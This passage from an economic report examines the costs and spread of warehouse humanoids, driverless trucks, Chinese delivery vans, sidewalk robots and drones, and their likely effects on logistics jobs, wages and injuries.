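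A larger contract gives a better idea of the rental price. One customer, also a related party, has agreed to rent 1,000 of the next model, Digit 5, for three years for more than $300 million, if Agility meets certain milestones. That is about $100,000 per robot per year. Agility's managers used the same rate on a call with investors, when they described a robot that earns $500,000 in five years. A robot's cost can then be compared with a worker's:

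cost per hour of work at a person's pace = yearly fee ÷ (hours worked in a year × speed relative to a person)

| Hours worked in a year | Speed relative to a person | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | 96% | $52 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 96% | $26 |
| 7,000 (20 hours a day) | 96% | $15 |
| 7,000 (20 hours a day) | 50% | $29 |

A worker whose pay and benefits total $60,000 a year costs about $30 an hour. The robot is cheaper only if it works at least two shifts at close to a person's speed, or nearly all day at half speed. One attendant paid $30 an hour for every ten robots would add about $3 to the hourly cost in the first three rows and $6 in the last, making the half-speed robot more expensive than the worker.

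These prices are well above RethinkX's projection that labour from the first humanoids will cost under $10 an hour. A robot that rents for $100,000 a year and works at a person's pace would have to run for 10,000 hours a year to bring the cost down to $10 an hour, but a year has only 8,760 hours. To meet the projection, the rental fee would have to fall or the robot would have to work faster than a person.

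### Whether warehouses need robots with a human shape

The argument for humanoids is that aisles, shelves, stairs and door handles already suit a human-sized body, so a humanoid could in principle start work without rebuilding the warehouse and switch tasks when demand changes. Keith and La put the initial cost of converting to a "smart" warehouse at $150 to $200 per square foot. For a 200,000-square-foot building, that is $30 million to $40 million, enough to rent 60 to 80 humanoids for five years at $100,000 a year each. An operator whose client contract ends in three years could take the humanoids elsewhere, but could not easily move installed conveyors.

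Moulin, who runs Exotec, a maker of specialised warehouse robots, replies that nobody would buy a humanoid to wash dishes when a dishwasher is cheaper and better. He puts the price of a typical humanoid at $50,000 to $250,000 and says that each extra joint and sensor adds to the cost. He thinks warehouses are the wrong place for an all-purpose machine because the work is predictable and repetitive. He has an obvious commercial interest, but Stanford University also concludes that other kinds of robot handle materials more effectively. Moulin expects humanoids to improve a lot within a decade and thinks they could suit homes and other places where tasks vary.

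Amazon's stowing robot supports the case for specialised machines. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that a person is still quicker at moving things around inside a bin. The robot nearly matches a person's overall speed because one device opens the bin's bands while another collects the next item. A two-handed humanoid would have to do these steps one after the other, like a person, and would need to be about as dexterous as one to reach the same speed.

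Brooks, the roboticist who dismissed Musk's vision of humanoids in the home, doubts that this will happen soon. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that developers train robots on videos of people at work, which leave out the sense of touch that much of human skill depends on. He also thinks people will expect a human-shaped robot to have human abilities and will reject it if it falls short.

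Kelleher partly agrees about hands. He wants a robot strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. In *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026), he says some humanoids in GXO's operations can now do the sorting. GXO is trying robots from five makers, some with legs and some with wheels.

In practice the two sides are closer than the word "humanoid" suggests. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Digit has birdlike legs and claw-like hands, and that Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst says the company never set out to copy the human form. Hurst says upcoming versions will be able to work alongside people. A robot that has to stay apart from workers needs its own space, so it loses some of the advantage of fitting into an existing building.

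A site that handles a million similar items a week can spread the cost of special machinery over all of them, but a small warehouse with changing clients cannot. Humanoids could be most useful for the short trips between machines that nobody has found worth automating. Digit does this work now.

### Company figures and official productivity data

A company's results can show that a machine works and roughly how fast, but they are a weak basis for estimating productivity across an industry. Companies choose which sites and tasks to publicise, and they seldom report the cost of the equipment or the hours of the people who maintain it. Amazon's gains are also weak evidence about the many warehouses that still have no robots.

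The Bureau of Labor Statistics index of output per hour in warehousing and storage fell between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s, even as Amazon's fleet grew from tens of thousands of robots to hundreds of thousands. If the robots made the whole industry much more productive in those years, something else more than offset the gain.

Part of the explanation is probably that the work changed. Suppose workers can ship 1,000 items an hour on pallets but only 50 an hour as single online orders, and that robots then double the second rate to 100:

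| | Items on pallets | Single items | Hours of labour | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 345 |
| After robots, with more online orders | 7,000 | 3,000 | 7 + 30 = 37 | 270 |

Items per hour fall by more than a fifth although nobody works more slowly. The BLS measures output by revenue adjusted for price changes, not item counts, which should allow for some of the extra service but perhaps not all of it. Hours and output also end up in different industries if a retailer's own fulfilment centre counts as a warehouse while the sales it makes possible count as retailing.

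Employment data give a rough check on productivity growth in more recent years. Warehouse jobs fell by 4.6% between March 2022 and June 2026. If warehouses handled the same volume of goods throughout, output per worker rose by about 1.1% a year; if volume grew by 2% a year, it rose by about 3.1%. Both figures overstate the underlying improvement, because firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and some had more staff than they needed in March 2022. The industry's wage bill is 0.36% of GDP, so even 3.1% a year would add only about 0.01 percentage points to annual economic growth.

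## Driverless trucks, delivery vans, sidewalk robots and drones in service

Tens of thousands of driverless machines now carry goods for paying customers on roads and pavements and in airspace shared with the public. Most are small vans in China, which handle less than 1% of the country's express parcels. American companies run driverless trucks, sidewalk robots and drones in much smaller numbers, and some of these companies still spend several dollars for every dollar they earn.

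### Trucks on American highways

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in spring 2025. Its trucks had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 (Aurora, *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026) and more than 440,000 by June (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Four or five ordinary long-haul trucks would drive about the 190,000 miles that Aurora added in those five months. American tractor-trailers cover roughly 190 billion miles a year, so together they drive Aurora's total in little more than a minute.

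The first trucks saved no labour, because an observer rode in the cab at a partner's request. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised a second generation that would run without an observer. These trucks entered service in late July, and Aurora expects their hardware to cost less than half as much as before, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. Roush, which fits the equipment, wants to be building 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

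Aurora sells its service in two ways. It can run and insure the truck itself, for which it aims to earn more than $2 a mile. Or a haulier can own the truck and subscribe to the driving system, for which Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile. Aurora wants to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027. The haulier Hirschbach Motor Lines plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028.

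The American Transportation Research Institute put the average cost of running a truck at $2.26 a mile in 2024, including about $1.00 for the driver's pay and benefits. Replacing the driver with a subscription at $0.85 a mile would save a haulier about 15 cents a mile, or 7%. Running each truck for more hours could be worth more than that. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year under the full service, or $400,000 each. To earn that at $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, about twice what a lone driver usually covers.

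At that mileage the subscription would cost $170,000 a year per truck, while Taylor and Waschik assumed at most $100,000 over a truck's whole life. Their estimate of the gain to GDP could still be right, because Aurora's profits also count towards GDP. But freight prices would hardly fall until rivals forced Aurora to charge less, and until then producers would have little reason to reorganise around cheaper transport.

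Aurora's prices also don't yet cover its costs. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, presumably because it spends heavily on development. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its annual rate in late 2026. If that rate is $80 million a year, 2027 revenue would be $200 million, or about 0.02% of American trucking's output.

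Other companies are at an earlier stage. Kodiak had ten driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025 and planned to start driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in autumn 2026.

### Delivery vans in China

China had about 47,000 driverless delivery vans at the end of March 2026, up from 35,000 three months earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. Two makers, Zelos and Neolix, account for nearly nine in ten. Neolix alone now has more than 30,000 vehicles in over 20 countries and regions, according to Browning (2026), *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*. They have driven more than 260 million kilometres, an average of under 9,000 each, because most are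 new.

A typical job is a short trip on a fixed route. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) describes a courier in Foshan who loads bags of parcels into a van the size of a golf cart and taps "depart" on a phone. The van drives 3 kilometres to a neighbourhood parcel station in about 20 minutes. Couriers used to make the trip on electric three-wheelers and needed at least two trips to move 1,000 parcels. The outlet estimates that the van has cut the cost of these transfers by about 30% and the time couriers spend on them by about 40%. The couriers use the saved time to collect parcels and deliver to people's doors.

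Running a driverless van costs 2,000 to 2,500 yuan a month ($300 to $375), according to a manager at the vehicle maker SAIC Maxus, and a vehicle with a driver costs about twice as much. At one station in Hangzhou, more than 20 driverless vans each carry at least 1,500 parcels a day. At that volume, a van costs about 0.05 yuan per parcel, less than one US cent. Chinese carriers earn about 8 yuan per parcel, so the vans automate a step that was already a small part of the delivery price.

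The monthly cost also gives a rough idea of how many vans one person must supervise. Neolix says a van costs less than 100,000 yuan to make, which is up to 1,670 yuan a month over five years. If the monthly figure includes the vehicle, 330 to 830 yuan would remain for electricity, insurance, repairs and remote supervision. A supervisor paid 8,000 yuan a month would have to watch at least ten vans, and probably many more.

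Some customers pay less than the service costs. Yicai found several platforms quoting tender prices under 2,000 yuan a month, below the break-even point, as new makers compete for orders. Such prices can last only as long as investors fund them. One proposal for lowering the actual cost is to use the same van for one retailer's orders by day and another carrier's by night.

Yicai puts driverless vans' share of express deliveries at 0.7%. If all 47,000 vans carried 1,500 parcels a day, as those in Hangzhou do, they would handle about 15% of the 175 billion parcels China shipped in 2024. Either the average van is much less busy, or the 0.7% excludes parcels that a van carries for only part of the journey. In Shenzhen, 837 vehicles served 2,890 routes in July 2026, or about 3.5 routes each, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026).

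### Sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots are wheeled boxes that carry a meal or a small bag of shopping at about walking pace. Starship Technologies, the largest operator, reported 2,700 robots and 9 million deliveries in October 2025, many of them on university campuses. Serve Robotics, which spun off from Uber in 2021, publishes more complete accounts, so its costs are easier to study.

Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but on an average day in the second quarter of 2026 only 792 were making deliveries, including indoor robots in hospitals. These were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about 12 hours each. Serve had revenue of $3.2 million in the quarter and spent $12.0 million on providing its services, not counting research and head-office costs. That spending comes to about $13.50 for every hour a robot was available.

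Serve's results don't include the number of deliveries, but revenue allows a rough estimate. Advertising made up nearly half of its food delivery revenue. If half of Serve's $2.3 million in fleet revenue came from delivery fees of $5, its robots made about 230,000 deliveries in the quarter, or three a day for each active robot, and each delivery cost Serve about $52. If the average fee was $2.50, each robot made about six deliveries a day at $26 each. The hospital robots make both estimates uncertain, but the robots clearly spend most of their time waiting for orders.

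Those orders depend on a few delivery apps. Uber has sold its remaining stake in Serve after disagreements over how to use the robots, and their contract runs until early 2027, according to CFi.CN's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026). Serve cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million. Its chief executive blamed changes in the partnership, not weaker demand. Serve has since signed a deal with Grubhub covering nearly 200 restaurants in Los Angeles. Revenue fell to $2.83 million in the third quarter, according to Sanders (2026), *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*.

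### Delivery drones

Drones have grown faster. Walmart announced its millionth drone delivery in May 2026 and was close to two million by August, according to *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026). That is up to 10,000 deliveries a day, since Walmart may have passed the first million some time before announcing it. Customers order things like eggs, ground beef and phone chargers. Walmart uses several drone operators, including Zipline and Alphabet's Wing. Walmart and Wing plan to have more than 270 sites in 2027, within reach of 40 million Americans.

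Amazon has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026, from 11 sites. The company says it will expand the service to nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as in August. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted in 2013 that the service would begin within four or five years, so the company's targets deserve some caution.

Zipline makes a delivery every 20 seconds, or about 4,300 a day. Scientific American puts its total at more than 2.5 million deliveries and 130 million miles. That averages 52 miles per delivery because Zipline's older aircraft serve distant hospitals in countries such as Rwanda. Home deliveries from an American supermarket are much shorter. Uber has invested in Zipline, and the two companies aim to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029. Zipline would have to double its volume about every five months to meet that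 target.

Meituan, the Chinese food delivery company, had made more than 450,000 drone deliveries on 53 routes by the end of 2024. Its drones fly mostly to fixed kiosks, where customers pick up their orders. The Irish company Manna flies to homes and had passed 200,000 deliveries by 2025.

### Pipedream's network in Austin

Pipedream's pipes are at a far earlier stage than its plans suggest. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) records an underground network on private land at a single address in north Austin, with pipes 24 and 72 inches wide, two vaults and three pickup kiosks, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Pipedream had earlier tested a 0.7-mile tunnel between an office building and a shop in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, according to Restaurant Business' *Underground delivery startup Pipedream raises $13M*.

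The Austin network serves Goods, a grocery store that opened in February 2026 with about 10,000 products. Customers order in an app, drive to the store and scan a code, and the groceries come up from below. TrendWatching reports that employees also fetch items from supermarkets such as H-E-B and Whole Foods on scheduled trips, which makes those orders slower. For now, the robots replace the walk from the stockroom to the customer's car, and customers still drive the groceries home.

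Pirate Wires' *A Network of Underground Thing Pipes Is About to Change Delivery Forever* describes a future service that costs under 25 cents a delivery. If the three kiosks handled 100 orders a day for ten years, the $100,000 of construction would come to 27 cents an order, before robots, electricity or staff. At 1,000 orders a day it would be 3 cents, so pipe delivery can be very cheap, but only where orders are frequent.

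Pipedream also aimed to make more drone deliveries than any competitor by the end of 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Pipedream Labs CEO on building underground robot delivery networks* (2025). With one store, it is very unlikely to overtake companies that make thousands of deliveries a day.

### The cost of one delivery

No operator publishes a full cost breakdown, so the next table combines real figures with assumptions. The sidewalk robot's costs come from Serve's accounts, assuming that all of Serve's depreciation relates to its robots and that each robot makes two deliveries an hour, far more than Serve's robots seem to make now. The drone's costs are based on spending $20,000 on the aircraft, its batteries and repairs over 10,000 flights, and on making three deliveries an hour. They also include one person who costs $30 an hour and is assumed to watch 32 drones, a ratio that American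 regulators have allowed Wing.

| Cost per delivery | Sidewalk robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $2.07 | $2.00 |
| Energy | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Supervision (for the robot, also repairs and field staff) | $4.65 | $0.31 |
| Loading by a worker at $30 an hour | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Handover | Customer comes outside | Drone lowers the package |
| Total | $7.73 | $3.86 |

The drone's total is close to Vernon's $4 figure for Manna, though other reasonable inputs would change it by a dollar or two. The total excludes rent and staff at the launch site. Energy adds little to either machine's total.

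Supervision would cost $10 a delivery if each person oversaw one drone, but when each person oversees 32, loading is the largest labour cost. The $1.50 loading cost pays for three minutes of work, but collecting ten grocery items from the shelves might take a worker ten minutes, which would cost $5. Pipedream's chief executive bought a fulfilment centre because he thinks slow order picking holds back every kind of automated delivery.

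The cost of a delivery by a human courier depends mainly on how many orders one trip can carry. If a van and its driver cost $300 a day and make 150 stops on a dense route, each stop costs $2. If a courier costs $30 an hour, including the car, and spends 20 minutes on one urgent meal, that delivery costs $10.

| Cost per delivery | Van on a dense route | Courier with one urgent order | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
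| Trip | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.36 |
| Loading | $0.25 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | $2.25 | $11.50 | $3.86 |

A drone delivery costs a third as much as a courier delivery but 70% more than a van delivery. The van driver spends only about three minutes per stop, so a drone saves little labour, and it has to fly back after every parcel. It would match the van's cost only on routes with fewer than about 80 stops a day. With an urgent order, the courier's whole trip serves one customer, and the drone replaces all of it. A courier who carries two meals at once halves the cost per meal, which narrows the gap between courier and drone on busy evenings.

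Customer fees are a poor guide to these costs. In 2025, Amazon charged American Prime subscribers $4.99 for a drone delivery, a price set while it was still testing demand. Serve's advertisers pay for part of each meal delivery, and investors pay for much of the rest. An advertising subsidy could last, but it would not grow as fast as deliveries, because a company that already has its name on 500 robots gains little from another 500.

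### Why the machines spread slowly

The last few metres of a delivery are the hardest for wheeled vehicles. Browning notes that a driverless van still needs people to load it, unload it and hand over the goods. Customers could come out to the van, but most students on Chinese campuses preferred to fetch their parcels from the station. DoorDash says its human couriers still make the vast majority of deliveries, including large orders and trips inside apartment buildings.

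Drones don't have to reach the front door, but they carry little. Amazon's limit is five pounds. Jeff Bezos said in 2013 that 86% of Amazon's packages weighed less than that, but the limit rules out a family's weekly groceries. Range is a tighter limit, because each launch site serves only the homes around it. Walmart and Wing's 270 sites would reach about 150,000 people each. Covering the whole American population at that rate would take about 2,300 sites, and many more in practice, because the first sites go where people live close together.

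Weather stops drones more often than it stops vans. Amazon suspended its drone deliveries for about two months in early 2025 after two aircraft crashed in light rain at a test site. Driverless trucks have had weather limits too, and Aurora has been relaxing them as its software improves.

Neighbours may also object. In 2024 the mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the federal regulator to oppose more Amazon flights after residents complained about the noise. Newer aircraft are quieter, and the Scientific American reporter expected a mosquito-like whine at Zipline's test site but didn't hear one. But ten times as many flights from the same few sites would still mean ten times as many interruptions. Packages can also land in the wrong place. In August 2026 an Amazon drone dropped a Texas customer's package into her swimming pool.

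Vans and sidewalk robots compete for space at street level. A human driver who can't find parking can stop in the road for a minute and move if someone honks, but a driverless van has to find a legal place to wait until the customer arrives, and a slow customer delays every later delivery. Sidewalk robots need wide, unbroken sidewalks that are clear of snow, which many American suburbs don't have.

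### The rules in the United States and China

No American federal law bans driverless trucks, and the states decide where they may run. Texas has been the easiest large state to operate in, though a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles without a driver. California long barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, but in 2025 its regulators proposed letting companies test them. Older federal rules can also be an obstacle. One requires the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road, which is impossible when there is no driver, and in October 2025 the federal regulator let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead.

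Federal vehicle standards assume a person behind a windscreen, so vans without a driver's seat can break them. A maker whose design does so needs an exemption, which has covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. At that rate, Neolix would need 12 years to build its present fleet. More than 20 states allow delivery robots on pavements, usually with weight and speed limits, but cities can often restrict them.

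Ordinary American drone rules require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which prevents useful deliveries. A delivery company therefore needs an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which DoorDash received in 2026, and separate permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace these individual permissions. It would let a company with a simple permit fly up to 100 delivery drones, while larger fleets would need a fuller certificate. Operators still needed federal and local approvals in August 2026, according to Sataua.

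China has no single national law for driverless vans, so companies must get permission from each city government, which decides which streets the vans may use. Will Zhao, Neolix's executive president, told Browning that the company needs wider access to public roads to gather the data that improves its software. China's national rules for drones took effect in January 2024 and require most commercial operators to hold a certificate from the civil aviation authority. In 2025 Meituan received a certificate that lets it fly drones beyond the pilot's sight across the country, though it still needs suitable airspace and landing places in each city.

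China's vans have spread faster than America's partly because many cities wanted them. The vans also do an easier job, because they drive slowly from a depot to a station, can follow the same streets every day, and have staff waiting at both ends.

### How small the present share is

Zipline estimates that Americans receive 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, or about 15 million a day, not counting Amazon, UPS and FedEx. Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States. The table compares the machines with the traffic they would replace, using an assumed figure of 500,000 for Amazon's "hundreds of thousands" of drone deliveries by mid-August.

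| Machines | Volume | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vans in China | Not published | Express parcels in China | 0.7% |
| Walmart's drones | Up to 10,000 deliveries a day | Instant deliveries in the US | Under 0.07% |
| Amazon's drones | About 2,000 packages a day | Amazon's US packages | 0.01% |
| DoorDash's drones | Tens of thousands so far | More than 10 billion DoorDash orders | Under 0.001% |
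| Aurora's trucks | 440,000 miles in 14 months | Miles driven by US tractor-trailers | 0.0002% |

Zipline projects that Americans would order 55 billion deliveries a year, more than one a day per household, if demand nationwide matched what it sees around Dallas. That may be too high, because people who live near a new drone site may be unusually keen to try it and Zipline has an interest in a large number. Its shared target with Uber of a million deliveries a day would equal about 7% of today's instant deliveries.

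The savings are still tiny at this scale. If Walmart's and Amazon's drones make 12,000 deliveries a day, and each saves the $7.64 difference in cost between courier and drone delivery, the total is about $33 million a year, or about 0.0001% of American GDP.

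## What automating logistics does to jobs and wages

Driverless vehicles and delivery drones have displaced few people so far, but many more people do work that these machines could take over. In May 2025 about 10.2 million Americans, 6.6% of all employees, worked in the seven main occupations that store, move and deliver goods. The counts and pay below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the last column lists work that machines already do somewhere.

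| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand freight and stock movers | 2,950,280 | $42,260 | Push carts, unload trailers |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $39,540 | Bring shelves to workers, stow some items |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2,062,040 | $59,710 | Drive a few Texas motorway routes |
| Light-truck drivers | 983,300 | $48,770 | Shuttle parcels in China, fly small ones |
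| Forklift and similar operators | 774,420 | $48,370 | Move pallets on fixed routes |
| Hand packers | 559,820 | $37,540 | Pack and label uniform goods |
| Couriers and messengers | 68,640 | $40,970 | Carry meals and small orders |

The courier figure is so low because the survey excludes self-employed workers, including most people who deliver meals for an app. Many stock movers and order fillers also work outside warehouses. Shops employ 35% of hand labourers and material movers, while transport and warehousing firms employ 22%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*. Warehouse robots don't affect the shop workers' jobs, but very cheap home delivery could, by taking customers from the shops.

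The bureau expects the number of stockers and order fillers to grow by 9% between 2025 and 2035, because online orders need people to collect them. It expects the number of hand packers to fall by 5%. Such projections mostly extend past trends, so they would miss a sudden improvement in robots.

### How many truck drivers are at risk

In a 2020 paper, the economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that automation puts 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul trucking jobs at risk, far fewer than the two or three million truckers' jobs cited in many headlines. The higher counts usually include people who drive vans or sell goods from their trucks. Most heavy-truck drivers also work locally, where driving is harder to automate.

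The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists duties besides driving, such as securing the cargo, inspecting the trailer before and after each trip, and reporting mechanical faults. Some drivers also load and unload. Federal rules allow at most 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift, which leaves three hours for everything else. A driverless truck still needs somebody to do this work, though one person at a depot could do it for many trucks.

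The estimated number of long-haul drivers depends on what counts as long-haul. Taylor and Waschik estimated 539,000 using Gittleman and Monaco's figures for trucks that usually travel more than 200 miles, which come from a 2002 vehicle survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul, which would mean more than a million people. It seems to count any driver on intercity routes.

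In a 2022 study, Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav counted driving hours instead of drivers. They assumed that trucks would drive themselves between hubs beside the motorway and that people would drive the city streets at either end. Using a national survey of shipments, they found that this could affect up to 94% of long-haul driving hours if the trucks could run in all weather, but about 10% if they ran only in the southern states, where most companies were testing them.

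They also concluded that extra local driving would not make up for the lost hours, although developers of the technology have said it would. A 1,000-mile trip takes about 20 hours at 50 miles an hour. If two of those hours are on city streets, automating the highway driving removes the other 18, and long-haul freight would have to grow tenfold for local driving to replace them.

### Why the forecast of few layoffs depends on turnover

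Taylor and Waschik reach a reassuring conclusion about layoffs. In their model, hauliers lay off long-haul drivers only on the fast adoption path, only for five years from 2032, and never more than about 10,000 a year. On the slower paths there are no layoffs at all. They calculate hiring like this:

new hiring = drivers needed this year − drivers needed last year + (turnover rate × drivers needed last year)

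When the result is negative, hauliers have to lay people off. The turnover rate of 10.5% a year comes from the bureau's projections and counts only drivers who leave the occupation, for example to retire. The much higher turnover that Vernon mentions includes drivers who move between hauliers, which doesn't shrink the total workforce.

To see how much the rate matters, suppose 250,000 long-haul drivers remain at the start of the worst year and hauliers need 36,000 fewer by the end. These rough figures are chosen to reproduce the peak of 10,000 layoffs.

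| Drivers who leave the occupation in a year | Number who leave | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,500 | 23,500 |
| 8% | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| 10.5% | 26,250 | About 10,000 |
| 15% | 37,500 | None |

Halving turnover more than doubles the layoffs. Turnover could well fall, because people are less likely to quit when they have no better job to go to. Taylor and Waschik expect any driver who loses a long-haul job to find a short-haul one, since about 138,000 short-haul drivers leave the occupation each year. But there would be fewer of those openings if driverless vans and local trucks arrived in the same decade.

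Even 23,500 layoffs a year would be few in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in a typical month. But the number of layoffs is a poor measure of how many jobs disappear. With automation, hauliers in the model hire about 20,000 long-haul drivers in 2050, compared with about 110,000 without it. Employment at trucking companies ends up 17% to 20% lower, mostly because fewer young people become drivers.

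The model assumes that nearly everyone finds work, so it can't show whether those people would. In the model, investment in trucks and other equipment raises demand for workers, making overall employment slightly higher than it would otherwise be, by 36,000 to 48,000 jobs in an average year. Taylor and Waschik also mention a much gloomier 2018 forecast by Groshen and colleagues of almost 1.8 million jobs lost by 2051, after allowing for turnover.

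### Amazon's plans to hire fewer people

Warehouse employment could also shrink without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employers will need to fill about 904,000 jobs a year for hand labourers and material movers, nearly all of them to replace people who leave. That is about 13% of the occupation's workforce. If employers stopped hiring and people kept leaving at that rate, half the workforce would be gone in about five years.

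Internal Amazon documents describe a strategy of this kind, according to an October 2025 New York Times article that apicciano reposted in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives told the board they hoped to keep the American workforce flat until 2033 while selling twice as many products, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. Selling twice as much with the same staff would require output per worker to grow by about 8% a year for nine years.

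The plans for individual sites give a better idea of how this would work:

| Site | Before or without the new robots | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, Louisiana (new) | About 2,700 workers | About 2,000 in 2025, with a further cut planned for 2026 |
| Stone Mountain, Georgia (refitted) | About 4,000 workers | As few as 2,800, handling 10% more items |

The 2,700 is inferred from the documents' estimate that Shreveport needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation. At Stone Mountain, each worker would handle 57% more items. Amazon planned no layoffs there and expected to reduce staff as people left. Layoff figures don't count people like the 28-year-old man living nearby whom the Times interviewed. He had passed the first screening for a job but had not seen an opening at the warehouse for five months.

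Robots also create jobs, though fewer than they remove. Shreveport employs more than 160 robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary pay starts at $19.50. That is roughly one technician job for every four jobs Amazon avoided adding.

Amazon disputes the conclusion. In Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, a spokeswoman said the documents appeared to reflect one team's view, not the company's hiring strategy, and that Amazon would hire 250,000 people for the holidays. Amazon did not tell the Times how many of those jobs would be permanent. Its head of operations said savings from automation had paid for new jobs elsewhere, such as in rural delivery depots. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Amazon's chief robotics technologist said even a highly automated warehouse could employ a thousand people or more, because more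 orders mean more errors for people to fix. A thousand people would be half of Shreveport's current staff.

Amazon's worldwide headcount fell from about 1.61 million at the end of 2021 to about 1.58 million at the end of 2025, even though its sales grew a lot. This fits the plan, but Amazon had also hired too many people during the pandemic, so robots may not be the reason. The headcount also leaves out the contract drivers who deliver most of its packages. The layoffs Amazon announced in October 2025 were instead in its offices, where *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) reported about 14,000 job cuts, or 4% of white-collar staff.

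### What a new fulfilment centre does to local jobs

Towns often offer tax breaks to attract a fulfilment centre, and economists disagree about how many jobs they get in return. In a 2018 study, Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, found that two years after Amazon opened a centre, warehouse employment in the county was about 30% higher but total private employment had not grown. Either the warehouse took workers from other employers, or it added too few jobs to show up in the total.

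A later study by Evan Cunningham found that Amazon's arrival in a metropolitan area raised the share of people in work by about one percentage point and average wages by 0.7%. Metropolitan areas may be a better unit than counties because many warehouse workers commute across county lines. But Amazon chooses places that are likely to grow, and neither study can fully remove that bias.

Sudheer Chava, Alexander Oettl and colleagues followed the pay of about 2.6 million retail workers and found that their income fell by 2.4% after a large online retailer opened a fulfilment centre in their county. Much of the loss came from shorter hours for part-time staff.

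These studies cover centres that needed thousands of workers. If a future centre needs half as many, local shops will still face at least as much competition, so a modest gain in local employment could become a loss.

### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Robots should make warehouses safer, since they take over much of the lifting and walking. Koetsier reports that Amazon's rate of recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 43% in six years. The figure is Amazon's own and doesn't separate the effect of robots from changes in training, work targets or reporting.

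Independent research is less encouraging. In 2020 journalists at Reveal obtained Amazon's internal injury records and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots. Robotic sites also tend to be the busiest, so this doesn't prove that robots were the cause. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran used official injury reports to compare Amazon's robotic and traditional centres more carefully. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic centres but 77% more minor ones.

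The two results are compatible because bringing shelves to the worker reduces falls and collisions but makes the worker repeat the same reach and twist all day. In the earlier example, removing all the walking raised a picker's rate from 60 items an hour to 150, so the shoulder makes two and a half times as many movements an hour. Robots that also did the picking would eliminate both this strain and the picker's job.

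### What factory robots did to employment

The best causal evidence on robots and jobs comes from factories. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated how many robots each market would have adopted, based on its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Europe. They used European adoption because a booming local factory might buy robots and hire people at the same time. In the version published in 2020, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42%.

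Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found more favourable results in 2018 using data on industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, half of IT's extra contribution in the United States after 1995. Total employment did not fall significantly, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. The two studies can both be right, because comparing industries across countries picks up the benefits of lower prices, while comparing towns measures the effects where the robots are installed.

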